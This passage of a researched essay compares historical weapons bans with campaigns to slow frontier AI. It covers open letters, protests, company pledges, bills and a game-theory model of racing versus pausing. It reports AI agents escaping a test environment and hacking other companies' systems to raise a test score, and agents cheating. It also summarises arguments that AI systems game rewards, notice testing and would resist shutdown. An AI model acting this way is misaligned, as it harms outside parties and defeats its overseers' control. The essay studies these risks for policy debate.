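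Selection effects can also make campaigns look weaker than they are. Activists took up landmines because armies were using them widely, and nuclear weapons because they could destroy whole countries. A campaign that modestly reduces the use of a very attractive weapon may achieve more than one that wins a complete ban on a weapon armies barely want.

Scholars often judge a weapon's utility after they know what happened to it. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who argued in a 1928 book on aerial bombardment that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Royse called expanding bullets inefficient and free balloons perfectly useless, but his rule would have looked weaker at The Hague in 1899. British officers badly wanted the bullets then, and delegates limited the balloon ban to five years because they expected better balloons.

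Campaigns also change how useful or how horrible a weapon seems. Watts notes that campaigners now publish detailed studies of how little a weapon achieves, as the Red Cross did for mines. If a ministry believes such a study, it may later look as if it never wanted the weapon. Crootof's example concerns horror. Military manuals now tend to say that biological weapons are forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty. The ban may have helped create the belief that now seems to justify it.

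There are also too few cases to test so many explanations. Eight factors, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only eight rows. The cases also influenced one another. Campaigners compared lasers to gas, and the landmine negotiations gave them a place to discuss lasers. Watts warns that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than any quality of the weapon.

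Predictions test a theory better than explanations of known outcomes do. In 2015 Crootof judged that states were unlikely to agree to ban autonomous weapons, and by November 2026 they had not. She also suggested that landmines might be an exception to the rule about effective weapons, because the United States had promised to stop producing and acquiring the kinds the treaty bans. The United States has since reversed that policy, and five countries have left the treaty. Both developments favour the view that utility matters most, though two predictions cannot settle the question.

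### The case for regulating early

If a ban can shape beliefs over time, ten years may be too soon to judge it. In *A matter of time*, published in *International Affairs*, Percy and Renic (2025) argue that early rules should be judged both on whether they restrained the weapon they were written for and on whether later lawmakers built on them. They examine explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers, and conclude that even failed rules can leave something useful behind.

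Campaigners against a new weapon have few victims to point to, and Percy and Renic find that they rely instead on grafting, which means comparing the weapon to ones already banned. Each ban can therefore help later campaigns against different weapons by giving them another comparison to use.

The bans on bullets support the argument best. The 1868 declaration helped critics of the dum-dum bullet win a second ban, and within half a century both the law and armies' conduct had changed.

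The evidence on bombing is weaker. Agreed limits on air attack came 78 years after the first ban, and memories of ruined cities may have contributed more to them than the older texts did. The laser ban appears to have worked from the start, so the case for it does not depend on results that came decades later.

The argument that a broken rule can lay the foundation for a later one needs a limit, because supporters could use it to excuse any failure. A fair test would be whether a specific later rule borrowed from the early one, and whether armies then behaved differently. The crossbow ban still fails that test after nearly nine centuries.

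Percy and Renic also hold that once governments regulate a weapon, they rarely stop. Recent events count against this, since the INF Treaty and New START have both ended and the mine ban has lost five members. Percy and Renic concede that early regulation guarantees nothing and that nuclear arms control has deteriorated.

Early rules can be badly drafted. The 1899 ban on gas shells, for example, left out gas canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans describe what a weapon is intended to do and leave out technical details that may change. The laser protocol did this by prohibiting lasers designed to blind.

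A weak early rule may also take the place of a stronger one. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes a disagreement over this risk among governments at the UN. Some fear that modest measures will close off meaningful regulation, while others see even a non-binding declaration as a foundation for later law. The history of gas weapons gives the second group some support, since the weak promises of 1899 and 1925 did lead to a strong convention. But Lena Trabucco's Hoover Institution essay attributes the strength of the modern ban partly to inspectors and institutions that can enforce it, and time alone did not produce those.

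The three cases cannot show whether acting early works better than acting late, because all three began early. A notice for an Oxford University seminar describes a wider project of six cases, including rules that governments made during a weapon's first use or after armies had used it widely. Late rules have sometimes succeeded. The Chemical Weapons Convention came almost 80 years after the gas attack at Ypres, and governments banned landmines when nearly every army already had them.

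The best moment may fall between the two. In an essay for the ICRC (2019), Renic placed it at the point of "viability", when people expect a weapon to be ready for battle soon. The laser campaign fits this well, since it failed in 1986 and succeeded in 1995, when such weapons were about to reach armies. Brazil's delegate to the UN talks on autonomous weapons spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity".

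### Restraint without fear of a reply in kind

The evidence that a norm restrained a state is clearest when the state still valued the weapon, could have used it and had no reason to fear that the enemy would retaliate with the same weapon. Few cases meet all three conditions.

The American refusal to use lethal gas in Vietnam comes closest to a case of moral restraint alone. The United States used tear gas there on a large scale, so impracticality does not explain its refusal to use lethal gas. The possible reaction of the Soviet Union and China complicates the case, but a state that holds back because it fears outrage abroad over breaking a norm is still restrained by stigma.

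The non-use of gas in the Pacific in 1944–45 is a weaker example, because Japan could have retaliated against Chinese troops. Price and Tannenwald also list the Spanish Civil War among the wars in which armies did not use gas even though they faced no threat of retaliation in kind. Italy sent troops to Spain soon after gassing Ethiopians. Its restraint there fits the idea that the norm protected Europeans better than others, but Italian commanders may not have seen much use for gas in Spain.

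Britain's change of policy on expanding bullets also meets most of the test. Most of Britain's colonial opponents had no factories to copy the bullets, but a European enemy could have, and the advantage Britain gave up was small.

The nuclear cases are harder to classify. When Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945, no other country had the bomb. But Japan was about to surrender, and no international norm against the weapon existed yet, so his decision is evidence of personal horror. By the time of the Korean and Vietnam wars, a taboo had at least begun to form, but practical doubts and the enemy's allies also gave American leaders reasons for restraint.

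The United States lost little militarily by giving up biological weapons and blinding lasers, or by its long abstention from mines. Norway's decision to stay in the mine ban may be one of the stronger examples of restraint, but no invasion has tested it.

Vietnam and the British bullets give the best evidence that a norm can outweigh a real military advantage, but in both cases the state that held back was not fighting for its survival.

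## The campaigns to stop or slow frontier AI

Most of the earlier bans concerned weapons that armies already had or could soon order. Campaigners against frontier AI want companies and governments to refrain from building systems that do not yet exist. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, because people might lose control of it. Private companies develop most frontier AI and expect to earn a great deal from it, so the campaigners have to overcome commercial as well as military incentives.

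### What the open letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, count more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask them to stop anything.

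The next large appeals were broader. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and two partners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers suggested possible limits, such as a ban on AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, but did not endorse any of them. They left out the word "extinction" because they thought it would keep most heads of state and organisations from signing.

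This vagueness helped win signatures, but it left governments without a focal point. The suggested limit on self-improvement shows how hard it would be to find one. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. If a manager's approval counts as human authorisation, a company could automate nearly all its research without breaching the limit.

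In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported it. In an early count, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, including religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. The demand is about as short as "no gas" but harder to apply, because companies improve their models step by step and nobody can say exactly which step would produce superintelligence.

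On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted governments to be able to slow the research, but did not say when governments should do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

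### PauseAI, ControlAI and street protest

Two of the best-known campaign groups are PauseAI and ControlAI. PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma, organises demonstrations for a halt to frontier development. ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, mainly lobbies legislators. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes street protest as a departure for people worried about AI safety, who had mostly played an "inside game", taking jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks and trying to influence decisions from there.

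The protests are still small compared with the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York in 1982. About two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A nationwide protest in October demanded a freeze on rapid AI development and action by Congress (KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covers the rally outside OpenAI). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and hundreds marched through London on 5 December (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

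A few activists have gone further. On 2 December Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent campaigners say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. They may hold back because drastic protest can drive away a movement's allies, so the gap does not prove that they are insincere. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist from another group, Stop AI, both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

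### The statement on Anthropic

The campaign's latest large appeal, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, attacks Anthropic. CAIS organised the statement, which was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing "to build it first". It also says the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

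The leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical without agreeing on what it should do instead.

Anthropic is easier to shame than its rivals because it has said more about safety, and a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise. If the statement hurts only Anthropic, it creates the one-sided stigma described in the game at the start, which restrains one competitor and helps the others. The statement's supporters can reply that a company with a reputation for safety makes the whole race look more responsible than it is.

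The share sale went ahead the next day. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories. Some investors may have stayed away because of the statement, but evidently too few to prevent a record sale.

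### Public opinion

Most Americans tell pollsters they favour caution. Roussel and colleagues cite polls from 2023 in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported the six-month pause and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In later polling, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban, published that figure, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported it.

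The poll questions differ too much to show whether support has grown. A majority backed a pause within months of the first letter, so many people were probably wary of AI before the campaigners reached them.

In 2023 fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans considered AI the country's most important political issue. Three years later it was a central issue in the midterm elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links this to concern about jobs, electricity bills and data centres' strain on local resources. These worries would exist without any campaign against superintelligence. They could also lead to different laws from those such campaigners want, because a town that turns away a data centre may only move it elsewhere.

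Some organisers want to combine the two kinds of concern. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London march, one protester argues that people can discuss AI's present effects and its less likely but very serious dangers without treating them as competing concerns. A wider coalition could bring the numbers PauseAI lacks, but many of the coalition's members might be satisfied with cheaper electricity or protection for their jobs.

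### Company promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Campaigners and worried employees had pressed for such commitments and probably deserve some of the credit.

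In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* reports that the company argued the world might become less safe if it paused while "less careful actors plowed ahead". Critics see this as a broken promise. The company's reasoning is that of a player in an assurance game, who will hold back only if the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

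Both positions may be sincere, but the change shows why a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on a voluntary pledge, which a company can withdraw when competition increases. Promises about military work have not lasted either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

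### Laws and proposals

Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none prohibits superintelligence. Members of Congress had proposed three major federal bills by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

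| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow |

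The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners want, because it could slow development, not just delay a model's release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would also have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing no bill.

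On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the campaigners' argument, but the compact as announced would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Governments had also not agreed on red lines by early December, less than four weeks before the deadline in the 2025 call.

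### The pace of development

No leading company paused in response to the 2023 letter, and several have since released many models more powerful than GPT-4. Axios calls building data centres and other AI facilities the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. The campaigns may have caused small delays, for instance by encouraging companies to test models for longer before release, but nobody has measured such an effect.

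OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but for a different reason. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies' systems to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

### What the campaigns caused

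The events of 2026 suggest that accidents influenced politicians more directly than protests did. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios credits this with pushing the Trump administration to act as gatekeeper for new models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later.

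Politicians who want new rules cite the same incidents. New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer says that the escapes make mandatory rules necessary (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The sponsors of three state laws call reports of AI agents cheating and hacking a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Neither statement proves what changed anyone's mind, since politicians tend to cite whatever will persuade their audience.

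Campaigners may still have influenced how people understood the accidents. Without years of warnings about losing control of AI, officials might have treated an agent that hacked another company as an ordinary security failure. Efforts to influence AI companies from within probably contributed too, because many people who worry about AI safety work at the companies whose employees signed the July letter. An effect of street protest is much harder to find. The largest rally reported that autumn took place months after the letter and only nine days before Burnham's announcement, and his government had very likely been working on the proposal for some time by then.

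Since 2023 the leaders of AI companies have moved closer to the campaigners' position. At Davos in January 2026 Amodei said that AI progress was too fast and called for regulation to force the industry to slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" once a person grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint because they feel unable to slow down alone. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, but companies also benefit from appearing responsible, and they give up little by asking for restraint that nobody has yet imposed.

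### Harrison's study of earlier protests

The history of other technologies offers a longer record than three years of AI campaigning. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for technologies that resembled AI in who developed them, what profit or strategic advantage they offered and how dangerous they seemed. He chose cases with a protest movement, defining protest broadly to include open letters and other public advocacy. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

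For each case he estimated the probability of the outcome with the protests and subtracted the probability without them. If a ban had a 70 per cent chance with protests and a 30 per cent chance without, the protests' influence would be 40 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
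| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Stronger British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
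| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

These figures are informed guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most cases and warned that he might have missed important factors. He spent 70 to 80 hours on genetically modified crops, and he also surveyed six historians.

Opposition to genetically modified crops rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed the public, although neither involved modified crops. Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use the alarm. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, Green parties in several governments supported restrictions, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new crops. Harrison found no march of tens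 of thousands in this period, so the small size of the AI protests does not by itself mean they will fail.

The geoengineering protests targeted individual experiments. The SCoPEx team planned a trial flight in northern Sweden to prepare for research on particles that reflect sunlight. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, demanded its cancellation, and about a month later a Harvard committee put the flight on hold. Protesters also opposed the SPICE experiment, but its lead scientist blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

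CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the danger in the 1970s and helped win the first national bans. Harrison attributes the later international rules more to scientists who advised governments and to the discovery of the ozone hole than to these campaigns. American officials also had a strong selfish reason to act. By one estimate, the rules would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country had followed them. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes.

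Harrison concludes that geopolitical incentives are "not overriding". His strongest example is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, large protests and electoral pressure from the Greens helped persuade Angela Merkel's government to give up nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy more expensive. Sweden and Kazakhstan are weaker examples because Sweden expected a small nuclear arsenal to deter little and cost a lot, and Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to disarm.

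He estimates that protests had much less influence on international agreements than on most decisions by a single government or university. He gives them at most 15 points of influence on the nuclear treaties and 10 on the CFC rules. These estimates matter most for the AI campaigns because a lasting pause in frontier AI would almost certainly need an international agreement.

Harrison also studied only cases in which somebody restrained the technology. The midpoints of his 11 ranges average about 24 points. If, for each of these successes, there were three comparable protests that changed nothing, the average would fall to about 6 points. His study shows that protest can contribute to restraint, but not how often it does.

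### Money and rivalry

Critics of the comparison object that few of these protests faced as much money or international rivalry. Harrison replied that several of them faced powerful companies. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and a 2010 German law that kept nuclear plants open longer was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. He accepted that AI might matter more strategically than his examples.

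In 2023 he valued Anthropic at about $5 billion and Monsanto, the leading seed company of the 1990s, at more than $47 billion in today's terms. By November 2026 Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion, about 300 times its earlier figure and about 30 times Monsanto's. A company's market value indicates how much investors would lose from a halt, though it doesn't measure the company's lobbying budget.

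Rivalry is the harder problem. European governments could reject modified crops on their own, and they risked little beyond somewhat more expensive food. The crops kept spreading elsewhere, and by 2018 farmers grew them on more than 70 million hectares in the United States, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe. A similar result for AI would leave Europe with strict rules while American and Chinese companies continued developing it. Harrison thought the United States could impose a temporary pause by itself because it controlled so much of the necessary hardware. American companies and officials now fear that a pause would let China catch up.

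### The campaigners' theory of change and its critics

Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, does not expect to shame AI companies into stopping. "I don't think that the pressure on companies will ever work," he said, as quoted by Future Humanism. PauseAI protests to make the danger too prominent for politicians to ignore, so that governments impose rules on every company at once. The organisers of the red lines call similarly argue that, without common rules, the most careful companies lose ground to the least careful. They want a treaty, national laws to carry it out and an international body that could inspect companies, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

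Campaigners need allies in government to turn public pressure into law. In 2023 Harrison considered the lack of such allies the main obstacle to a pause. Many more politicians now take the danger seriously, but most of them propose tests, disclosure and powers to block dangerous models. Campaigners could treat these measures as steps towards a ban, since a regulator that can evaluate models could also help verify a pause. The measures could instead reassure the public enough to weaken demand for a pause.

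Some people who share the campaigners' fears doubt that mass protest is the right method. They would prefer politicians to hear from scientists, because they worry that politicians will respond to the loudest complaints, which may concern harmless or useful kinds of AI, and miss the technical reasons to fear superintelligence. Harrison thinks the two approaches help each other, because experts who advised governments on CFCs and on Kazakhstan's weapons benefited from public pressure.

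Other critics reject the goal. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that soon after the superintelligence statement, Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country. The statement does not say that the United States should stop alone, but it does not explain how to get China to stop either. Roussel and colleagues use a game theory model to argue that both countries could come to want a moratorium out of self-interest if they were worried enough about losing control of AI.

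## Whether belief in the danger could change the incentives to build frontier AI

A government can ban mustard gas without giving up chemistry, but banning a frontier AI model means losing civilian uses too, because the same model can write software for a hospital, a bank or an army. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the hardest to restrain on every one. The table omits his eighth rating, on how far economic and military motives coincide, because it largely repeats the first.

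| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by level of enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Hidden in software |
| Reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
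| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Warning time | Decades | Decades | Years |

Some of these contrasts are too sharp. The Soviet Union hid its germ factories for about 15 years, and conventional weapons are a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent. Dasdan rates the barriers to entry as low, although he estimates that developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As evidence that the cost is falling, he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he says matched leading models' reasoning in early 2025 with far less computing power.

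His argument about money and prestige is stronger. So much of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI that stopping frontier development would anger savers as well as companies. Leading the world in AI also brings a company admiration, which leading in nerve gas would not.

Scharre and Lamberth, who wrote about military AI in general, add that "no AI" would be a hopeless focal point, and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Campaigners against superintelligence have a narrower target, though its boundary is still unclear.

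The military value of AI is also uncertain, though many officers expect it to transform war. Armies had high hopes for gas in 1915 too, and lost them through experience. With superintelligence, the makers might not survive a disappointing trial. As with autonomous weapons, rivals would also struggle to tell who was keeping an agreement, and a state could change its software after the inspectors left.

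### A danger to the state that builds it

A state that lost control of a superintelligent system might harm itself as badly as its enemies. This is another difference between frontier AI and the banned weapons, and it could make restraint easier. Gas sometimes blew back over the troops who released it, and germs could have infected an attacker's own people, but a careful army could limit those risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see loss of control as the new danger in an AI race. The other two dangers, that a rival wins or that the race leads to war, are familiar from earlier arms races.

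Rendall and colleagues expect trouble because of how companies train AI. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, and frontier models can often detect when people are testing them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could hurt people without hating them, perhaps by using resources they need, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely this is, but think the possible loss is too large to ignore.

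A government that believes the warnings about uncontrolled AI has a reason to hold back that does not depend on shame. In the two-state game at the start, campaigners who spread this belief would lower *g*, the gain from acting alone, without changing the stigma cost. They could also persuade governments that stigma would not sway. A ruler who controls the press and has few allies loses little from foreign disgust, but an uncontrolled AI system would endanger that ruler as much as anyone.

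### A game with a shared catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues build this idea into a game between two states. Each state either races, which means that it keeps developing AI with ordinary safety measures, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still build superintelligence first, but more slowly and, by assumption, without risk. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

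- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, measures the catastrophe in units of a safe win. Both states suffer it, whichever of them causes it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how reliably a lead in capability turns into victory.

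Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

A simplified example leaves out the gap and the uncertainty. Suppose that one state races alone and is certain to finish first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. It gains a prize of 1 if nothing goes wrong and loses *C* if there is a catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average. That is 0.55 if a catastrophe is twice as bad as the prize is good, and it becomes negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7.

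A sensible government, however, would compare racing with what it would get by pausing. If a pause left it with an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5, it would race only while *C* was below about 2.3, but if a pause meant certain defeat, worth 0, that threshold would rise to 5.7. A state so far ahead that it would win nine times in ten after pausing has no reason to race alone, because pausing would be worth 0.9 and racing only 0.85 even if *C* were zero.

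The assumed probability of a catastrophe matters as much as its assumed severity. At a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, *C* would have to exceed 19 before racing alone had negative value. Campaigners would have to convince governments both that a loss of control would be terrible and that it is reasonably likely.

### Four possible worlds

The full model adds the chance of losing. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are level. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1 this factor is about 4.5, which raises an even chance of winning to 82 per cent. The table applies these formulas to two equal states when the winner takes everything.

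| Cost, *C* | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival races | Pause, rival races | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Both pause or both race |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. At a cost of 2 or 4, the states are in an assurance game called Trust, in which each wants to pause only if the other does. At a cost of 10, they are in Safe Harmony, where racing is so dangerous that each pauses whatever the other does. In the fourth world, Subversion, which appears only when one state is ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

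The paper's appendix gives the cost *C* at which a state should switch from racing to pausing. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, the state should pause once *C* is at least (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1. If the rival races, the state should pause once *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1. A stronger rival has a higher *q*, which raises both thresholds.

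| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

A laggard may therefore race even though it fears the same catastrophe as the leader. With a gap of 0.2, it would win only 12 per cent of the time if both paused, but 38 per cent if it raced while the leader paused. When *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 2.5, the extra chance of winning is worth the danger to the laggard, so it races while the leader pauses. Once *C* passes 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause too. By then the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so both can pause without trusting each other.

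The thresholds also fall if winning matters less or speed is a less reliable route to victory. For equal states, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ, which measures how little a state gains by cutting corners, instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

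### How far to trust the model

The answer depends on *C*. At *W* = 1 the scale sets defeat at 0, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, compared with how much better victory is than defeat. If someone believes that life under a rival's AI would be no better than extinction, *C* is zero for them, and a state that is level with its rival or behind it should race whatever the rival does. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". Campaigners would have to change how such officials see defeat as well as how they see AI.

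The model also overstates the appeal of a pause, because it assumes that the winner after a joint pause eventually builds superintelligence without risk. Pausing would be much less attractive if years of safety research still left a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The game has only two players and one round, and neither player can cheat in secret. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more states, pausing would make sense under a narrower range of conditions.

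They also leave for later work the possibility that the two governments hold different beliefs. Suppose one of two equal states puts *C* at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The worried state will pause whatever its rival does, and the rival will race. A campaign that convinced only Washington could produce this result, as can a stigma that only one side feels.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the open letters and polls, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the Bletchley summit that November, where 28 countries recognised catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters. The paper's evidence best fits the years up to 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that the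 Trump administration has since announced that it wants global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. Even a government that acknowledges the danger at a summit may value avoiding it at far less than 1.6 times the prize.

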